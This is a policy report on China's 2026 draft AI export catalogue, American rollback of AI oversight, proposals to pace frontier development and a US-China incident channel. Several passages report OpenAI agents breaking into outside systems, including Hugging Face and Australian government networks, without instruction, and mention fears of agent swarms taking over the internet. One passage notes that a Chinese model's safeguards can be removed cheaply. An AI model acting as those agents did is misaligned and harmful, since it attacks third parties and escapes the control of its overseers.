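Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), began in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, China's Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, and the state planning agency then led a security review. In April 2026 the agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

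Chinese officials were claiming authority over Manus even though it had already left the country. They also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. In early June they issued sweeping rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. Chinese founders could no longer count on being able to sell to an American company by moving to Singapore.

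The Commerce Ministry was meanwhile considering limits on the models themselves. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites three people who described meetings that summer with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). The participants discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, though perhaps only future ones. Officials also talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and about restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

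At a roundtable in May, some Chinese legal experts sought to go further, proposing three tiers for open-source AI. Developers would only have to register basic tools, but more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China. This would have given officials power over domestic releases as well as exports. The proposal the government published in October was much narrower.

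### The draft catalogue of October 2026

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It covers know-how, such as designs and production methods, but generally not the products made with it. On 16 October 2026, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

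The most important AI entry covers the "core technology" of large models. This includes the weights, saved versions from during training, the source code, the architecture, and methods for training a model or running it faster. A company would need a licence to export any of these if the model meets one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for weights;
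- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure at the time of export.

The first threshold, 10^26 operations, is an American one, used in President Biden's 2023 order on AI and in the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Ministry said it had consulted international practice. ChinaTalk reports that as of 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the threshold, and that the largest had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that amount.

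The parameter test covers more models, because many Chinese labs are short of chips and build models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token, or fragment of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter used. One of Alibaba's models has 2.4 trillion parameters but, judging by its name, uses only about 95 billion for each token. It would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 175 trillion tokens, while a model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters would reach that total after about 7 trillion tokens.

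Only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 have 2 trillion parameters or more, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. A lab could avoid the test by keeping its models just under 2 trillion parameters, but it would have to give up building larger ones. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

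The ranking test is the vaguest. A model can qualify through its overall performance, a specialised ability, its worldwide use, its safety, its training efficiency or "others", so a company could need a licence because its model ranked well on safety. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and ranking bodies often disagree, so a company might not know whether it needs a licence.

Other entries depend on the training data or the use. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists them in detail. The draft would ban exports of:

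- AI that writes malicious code, alters it to escape detection and can attack critical systems;
- high-performance agents for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure;
- models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category.

A model trained on "important data", the next category down, would need a licence even if the data never left China. An exception applies if such data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the total and the company meets several other conditions, such as ensuring that the model doesn't reproduce the data. Licences would also cover AI that finds software flaws, the design of advanced AI and memory chips, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips.

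### Online access and open weights

For the large models in the licensing category, much depends on how the model reaches foreigners. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the Commerce Ministry's explanation, which distinguishes several routes:

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online, through an app, a website or a connection to the customer's own software | No licence |
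| As weights already published | No licence |
| As newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| On servers abroad that the Chinese company owns | Licence, possibly automatic |
| On a foreign company's servers | Licence, with no fast track announced |

The Chinese draft controls the transfer of weights but does not restrict online use. This is nearly the reverse of the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, which stopped foreigners from using the models online. Under the draft, a Chinese lab could keep selling access to a restricted model to customers worldwide while its own staff ran the servers.

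The exemption for published work also gives labs a reason to release large models before the rules take effect. After that, they would depend on the automatic licence, which the ministry says will let an export go ahead as soon as a company reports it. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks it is unclear what this will mean in practice, and expects new paperwork to delay or prevent some deals with foreign cloud companies. Even if the ministry approves every application at first, it could use the licence requirement to refuse later ones.

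### Registration before the final rules

The proposal was open for comment until 15 November, but one part took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and this includes exports they had begun but not finished. They must register if they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad;
- license it for use abroad;
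- come under foreign ownership or control.

The ministry can add other cases. Companies have to judge for themselves whether a planned export is on the list.

ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and thinks the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license. The requirement to register a change of control is a direct response to the Manus case. Once the catalogue is final, a similar sale would need an export licence, so officials could block it without using their powers over investment.

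The catalogue still seems to have been a draft in early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, both describe it as a proposal. However, the law firms may have written their articles before the consultation closed. The delay doesn't free companies from control, because registration lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

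### Denial presented as safety

The Commerce Ministry presented the AI entries partly as a safety measure. It warned that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI to attack critical systems, and said the rules would help keep AI under human control. Both dangers are real, but the draft does little to prevent a loss of human control because it doesn't require anyone to test a model. The American chip rules don't require testing either.

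China has some capacity for stronger oversight. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July AI conference in Shanghai, Paul Triolo describes a growing network of institutes that evaluate advanced models. The most capable may be the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models itself and so knows how to examine them. But Triolo sees little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a private company's model before release. Alvin Graylin found that regulators still care mainly about politically sensitive content, and that the leading labs treat safety as a matter of compliance.

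### Fear of Mythos or growing confidence

Reuters's sources linked the summer's talks to fear of the American model Mythos. Two of them said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that it could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. The timing is consistent with this account, since Anthropic announced Mythos in April and the talks followed within about three months. The entries on malicious code and software flaws are also consistent with it.

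But keeping Chinese models in China would not protect a Chinese power station from Mythos. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, drew the more obvious conclusion that China needs its own Mythos. Fear of Mythos could still make officials reluctant to give foreigners an equally dangerous Chinese model. However, the sources reported the worry alongside the talks, which is weaker evidence than an official saying that the worry led to the talks.

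Singer and Sheehan offer a different explanation. They argue that Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically weak, because it needs growth, and tightens it when it feels strong. They divide Chinese AI policy into four periods:

| Period | What the government did |
|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Invested heavily and regulated little, in order to catch up |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Reasserted control over technology companies |
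| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Loosened restrictions after ChatGPT showed an American lead |
| Since early 2025 | Regained confidence after R1, but with a weak economy |

The dates support this account. The advice against travel came more than a year before Mythos. In July 2025 the government added battery technologies to the same export catalogue. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them. The order on Manus came in the same month as the Mythos announcement, but it followed two reviews of a deal signed in December, so officials had almost certainly begun reviewing the deal before they heard of the model.

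The October draft also suggests motives other than Mythos, because fear of an AI system that hacks computers can't explain new controls on solar panels. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, Chinese analysts give a reason much closer to Singer and Sheehan's: China used to depend on imported technology and now also exports its own. Mythos probably made the talks more urgent and may have influenced the entries on hacking, but Beijing was already tightening control.

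The Carnegie account has weaknesses too. Singer and Sheehan are mostly concerned with ideological control over companies at home, which differs from export licensing. They also wrote that the two forces behind Chinese policy were pushing in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, because confidence was high and growth was weak. Their theory therefore did not clearly predict what Beijing would do next. China also doesn't lead in AI as it does in batteries. People at the Shanghai conference described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the best foreign ones. If leaders can feel strong and weak at the same time, the theory can fit almost any decision they make.

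Beijing has also tightened its rules when Americans were about to gain control of Chinese technology. In 2020 it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Meta's attempt to buy Manus preceded the new rules on foreign control. The prospect of American control explains the ownership rules better than fear of Mythos or general confidence does, but it does little to explain why officials would want to license the publication of weights.

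Retaliation is the least supported explanation for the draft. UDN's *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, a Taiwanese press report, calls the draft a counterattack against American chip controls in its headline but offers no evidence of that motive. The Commerce Ministry said the revision was not aimed at any country. The draft appeared during the trade truce, while China's mineral controls were suspended, and a month before the American rule on renting chips abroad. American influence is clearer in the draft's method, since Beijing adopted a threshold that Washington had used and then abandoned.

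### Why Beijing might keep models open

The July reports of the talks were hard to reconcile with what Chinese lab leaders told Graylin in Shanghai. They said they felt no government pressure to close their weights, and described Alibaba's more closed approach to some models as a business decision. Graylin thought the labs might not know of the plan, officials might disagree about it, or it might be narrower than a general move to closed models. The automatic licence for open-source releases suggests that it was narrower.

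Beijing has commercial reasons to limit its controls. Chinese labs earn little at home from models that produce text, so they increasingly depend on foreign customers. Open weights help attract those customers and let a lab that is short of chips spread its model, because users run it on their own machines.

Openness also helps Chinese diplomacy. At the Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping presented it as central to China's approach to AI, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new AI organisation based in the city. Many of them are developing countries that want cheap models they can run themselves. Kristy Loke, who co-wrote the conference account, traces this policy to the American sanctions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, which from 2018 pushed Beijing to build its own technology while keeping its links with foreign researchers. By this reading, American restrictions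 encouraged China to be open rather than to respond with similar restrictions.

These reasons may not last. A lab that already has foreign customers needs open weights less, and both central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups. DeepSeek, which intends to keep publishing its weights, is now partly state-owned. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off its models, though it is not doing so now. The threat applies only to new versions, since foreign users keep the weights they have already downloaded.

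### The House chairmen's report

Some American politicians would rather not depend on the next version at all. The House report on American companies' use of Chinese models, published on 20 November 2026, came from a seven-month investigation led by Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China. Its 12 recommendations include, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*:

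- banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts;
- removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- stopping the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them.

An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies.

The chairmen compare the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about this equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The comparison is only partly convincing. A model can be harder to find than a radio on a tower, because developers can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. But according to the same foreword, replacing a model can take months, whereas replacing the equipment took years.

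Cursor, a popular coding tool, is an example of this dependence because it built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the company has now told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". The investigation apparently led Cursor to reconsider without any new law.

The chairmen's strongest argument concerns hacking. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A federal ban on using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who can use them without permission. China's draft might not do much either, because it would not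 apply to weights already published, and the successor to Zhipu's model could get an automatic licence if officials classed it as restricted rather than prohibited.

The chairmen opened their investigation in April, six months before Beijing published its draft, so the investigation did not begin as a response to it. The two proposals could still reinforce each other, because Beijing could make new Chinese model weights harder for Americans to get and a federal ban would give American companies less reason to want them.

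The chairmen also found that no American open-weight model can compete on price and performance. They recommend a national programme to build one, with public computing power, shared facilities for evaluating models and lawful access to American frontier models for training. In the case of American open-weight models, competition with China would lead to less secrecy, and developers would give up control over who uses them.

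## Competition with China as a reason for less oversight

American politicians have also cited competition with China as a reason for fewer safety rules. In 2025 President Trump revoked the main federal order on frontier models, and he and his allies tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The European Union then moved to postpone part of its AI Act, partly to help its companies compete. Competition was one of several reasons for these decisions, and in some cases it probably wasn't the main one.

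### The American and European rollback

President Biden's order of October 2023 made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that promised to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats this promise as typical of the period.

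Trump had promised the repeal during his 2024 campaign, and DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, so the model can't have caused it. A week later, his AI adviser David Sacks cited R1 to justify the decision, arguing that Biden's order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Republicans also objected to the order on ideological grounds, claiming in their 2024 platform that it imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

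In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Abiri notes that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. They also complained that companies might have to follow fifty different sets of rules, a reasonable concern that doesn't depend on competition with China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The argument about China did not persuade even the president's own party, some of whose members wanted states to keep laws that protect children and musicians.

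Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he cited a race with adversaries but also objected to state rules against discrimination by algorithms. Between the two attempts, California had passed a law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A federal ban on state AI laws could have blocked that kind of oversight without replacing it.

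In Europe, the argument was more about business than security. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Commission wanted to make European companies more competitive, and dozens of them, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a pause. Another reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The Trump administration had also been pressing its allies to regulate less. The proposal left in place most of the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, so its effect on frontier labs was limited.

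AI companies had been using the argument about China for years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article is based on a forthcoming paper that traces how companies used the supposed race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Its authors criticize the idea of a race, and companies' use of the argument doesn't show that it persuaded officials. But that use helps explain how the same fear could support both tighter export controls and looser safety oversight.

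### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments that follow it intend to secure an unbeatable lead first and write the rules afterwards. In Abiri's view, this makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

1. **Durable lead.** A burst of unregulated speed produces a gap that rivals can't quickly close.
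2. **Low drag.** Rules slow developers down so much that removing them makes a real difference in the race.
3. **Net security benefit.** Being first protects a country more than hurried, lightly governed releases endanger it.

Abiri counters the first with several measures of how fast China caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and almost twelve times as much private investment. But computing became cheaper, developers published their models, and researchers who changed jobs took their knowledge with them.

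These scores exaggerate how far China has caught up. MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the gap must shrink as both countries' models approach that limit, even if one country's models are still much better at harder work. The lag in months is more informative. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI.

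China matches a typical American advance in about seven months, but the United States has stayed ahead by making new ones. This partly supports Abiri's argument, because a country that can keep its lead only by continuing to advance may never reach a point where it can safely stop and write the rules.

Abiri's evidence against the second assumption comes mostly from other industries. The American drug regulator's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress set deadlines and charged companies fees to fund the reviews. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent. Within AI, IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it took to clear outside data by 58 percent. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act,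 which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

This is the weakest part of the article. The drug and finance examples show that a regulator can become faster, but they don't show that development is faster with regulation than without it. A 9.9-month review would also take longer than the American lead over China. Abiri presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence from AI regulation, but the investors were answering questions about digital assets, which usually means cryptocurrencies.

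To show that China isn't lawless, Abiri notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. But the example also counts against Abiri's argument, because it shows that rules can delay a developer by as much as the entire lead. Later Chinese models mostly cleared the process within weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork, so the length of the delay depends heavily on how officials run the system.

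On the third assumption, Abiri groups the dangers by when they are likely to arrive. Cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation come first, followed by AI help with biological weapons. Governments can limit that help by having suppliers screen DNA orders and by testing models before release. In the long term, developers might lose control of AI that is more capable than people. A country that drops its safeguards to go faster reaches each of these dangers sooner, and its adversaries soon have the same abilities because AI spreads quickly.

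That is a good argument against racing, but it is less likely to persuade a government that expects its rivals to build dangerous models anyway. Although American rules can't stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model that has no safeguards, they can still prevent accidents at American labs, which caused most of the serious incidents of 2026.

The title also implies that one country's deregulation leads others to deregulate, and the evidence for this is mixed. The European delay fits fairly well, but China's loosening does not, because the period that Singer and Sheehan describe was ending when Trump revoked Biden's order. Even Abiri describes the Chinese loosening as narrow, since Beijing kept its rules on content and security.

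### What a short lead could be worth

Someone who thinks safety rules would make the United States lose its lead can accept nearly all of Abiri's figures. A seven-month lead may have mattered little in 2024, but AI now does a growing share of AI research. If a lab reaches the point where AI doubles its pace of research seven months before its rival does, it will have done fourteen months' worth of work at the old pace by the time the rival gets there, so its lead will have doubled. If the pace keeps rising, the country that is slightly ahead at the right moment could end up with a decisive advantage. Abiri concedes that sacrificing safety might be rational if a year of superiority were decisive.

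American rules also don't bind Chinese labs. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, the most dangerous abilities might arrive only slightly later, but under a rival government's control. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made this case in October 2026 when he said that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*). He added that falling behind would increase the danger from adversaries.

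This reply is much stronger against some rules than others. A cap on the computing power that labs may use for research would slow them down. But Biden's order mostly required labs to report test results, which they can do while training continues, so it seems unlikely to have delayed any lab by seven months. The reply also depends on AI speeding up AI research, the development that has most alarmed the people who run the labs.

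### Slowing down by no more than the lead

In August 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow AI development (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The following month, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

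He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without any instruction to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
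2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between companies.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The second step has a limit, Amodei argues, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake the democracies if they slow down by more than their lead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and more protection against distillation and theft (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In his plan, denying technology to China gives the democracies more time for safety oversight at home.

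The lead over China looks too short to provide the extra time Amodei hopes for. He thinks another year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. ChinaTalk estimates the lead at about seven months by release date, plus perhaps two more because American labs wait longer to release finished models. By Amodei's own rule, the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, which is about nine months.

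But that rule assumes Chinese labs would keep advancing at the same speed if American labs slowed down. Chinese labs learn a great deal from American models, by distilling them and by waiting for new methods and training data to become cheap. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American labs held back each new model for six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of new material to copy, so the gap might hardly change. A limit on computing power would shrink the American lead more, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

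The estimate of 13 or 14 months is rough. It starts from a finding by the Institute for Progress that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute then estimates, from scarce evidence, that distillation lets Chinese labs make up half of that.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States has room to slow down, because its real advantage is computing power. Parrack counts nine units of AI computing power in the United States for each one in China. If China used half of its unit for research, a single American lab could match that with half a unit. That would leave the United States 8.5 units to run AI for companies and the armed forces, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. If three American labs each matched China's research, the ratio would still be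 15 to 1.

Parrack adds that haste can also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks or months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of them. The argument is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its computing power in one project while American companies compete with each other. A large stock of chips is also less reassuring if the other side reaches a decisive ability first.

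Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that American politicians would ever consider their country's lead large enough to slow AI development. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard from several people that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

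Qian thinks the number keeps moving because Americans combine the gap between the best models with other supposed Chinese strengths, many of which matter little at the frontier:

- **Talent.** Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips.
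- **Data.** China's surveillance produces a lot of data, but labs now gain more from specialised training material, some of which Chinese labs still buy from abroad.

Qian argues that as long as people worry about all of these at once, "get ahead first" will always work as an objection to any limit on speed.

Qian's evidence about Washington is anecdotal, but Anthropic has also left the size of a sufficient lead undefined. In its safety policy, Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model while the company has a "significant lead". American officials have good reason to want a wide margin, since R1 surprised them in 2025 and they can't be sure what Chinese labs have not yet released, but this doesn't justify a margin without an upper limit. A government serious about slowing down could commit in advance to slower development once the country reached a specific lead, such as nine months on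 a chosen measure.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to exclude China from AI governance (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). China had some reason to see it that way, because the plan depends on tighter controls on chips for China. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead can make the leader safer, but greater hostility can cancel that benefit.

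### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump refused to slow development, but in the White House Accord of 29 September he asked companies to be more careful. The accidents that led to the accord were widespread. OpenAI alone warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour, according to Parrack.

The outside audits that the companies promised are voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a government auditor nor specifies how to test a model, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality. The signatories are supposed to meet and agree on standards. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, but it sets no date or condition for doing so.

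On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SIF), a task force led by Clayton and named using the president's preferred term for AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) lists its other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called Amodei a liar. The group answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's proper role, so its report should arrive in February 2027.

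The task force is also examining how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and how agencies could use their existing powers to respond better. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), when the task force began work in mid-October, it told labs to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. Trump had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

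The Justice Department then set up a task force of its own. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and will write guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance measures. It has also absorbed the department's earlier AI task force, which the attorney general created in January 2026 after Trump's order against state AI laws. The same office could therefore prosecute misuse of AI and sue states that try to regulate AI.

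| | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | Commits six companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Penalties, a government auditor, a common test |
| **Super Intelligence Force** | Coordinates agencies, asks labs to report incidents, recommends policy | Any announced power to block a release or fine a lab |
| **Justice Department task force** | Coordinates investigations and lawsuits under existing law | Power to write safety rules |

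The accord could still have some legal effect through the members' own agencies. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, so a lab that advertised an audit it never had would risk FTC action. The lab would be penalized for the false claim, even if its model were also unsafe, because this power doesn't cover model safety itself.

Competition with China helps to explain why the White House asked for so little. Trump gave the task force the job of keeping the United States ahead in AI. In its memorandum, the Justice Department also asks for proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". But Trump has long disliked regulation of most industries, so it is hard to know how much more he would have required if China had been far behind.

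The accord and the task force did not restore the compulsory reporting that Trump had ended in January 2025, but officials had since gained influence over releases through the June order on hacking tests and the August framework. The federal government cited competition when it removed one kind of oversight, and less than two years later it was improvising replacements that depend more on companies' goodwill and officials' discretion.

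### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Four days before the accord, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had already agreed on a formal dialogue before the summit, according to SGGP's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập kênh liên lạc*, a Vietnamese report. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely. They agreed to:

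- exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November 2026;
- set up a channel through which each government can contact the other about AI incidents.

The channel allows either side to warn the other of an incident, but neither published statement defines an incident or requires a government to report one. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026)), which suggests that they saw AI accidents partly as a possible cause of conflict.

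In 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Australian government systems without being told to. If they had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Chinese officials would have had trouble telling whether it was an accident or an American attack. A quick message from the US government could help if they believed it.

No use of the channel had become public by early December, and it is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Governments often keep such contacts quiet, so the channel may be in use despite the lack of news.

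Rivalry gave the two governments a reason to create the channel, since allies have less need to prove that an attack was an accident. The channel was also easy to agree on, because neither side had to slow down or give up any technology. But rivalry seems to have prevented a more demanding agreement. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Xi was more cautious and spoke of keeping AI under human control, but he did not publicly propose a limit on either country's models.

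The agreement is more practical than the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at a 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. According to Abiri, that declaration committed them only to another meeting. But the channel is still far from the third step of Amodei's plan, which would need limits on development and a way to verify them.

Rivalry could also discourage the two governments from using the channel. To convince Beijing that a break-in was an accident, American officials might have to explain which model did it, what the model could do and how it escaped its developer's control. Governments normally hide such details from competitors, particularly if the model is unreleased. Chinese officials would face the same choice if one of their labs lost control of an agent.
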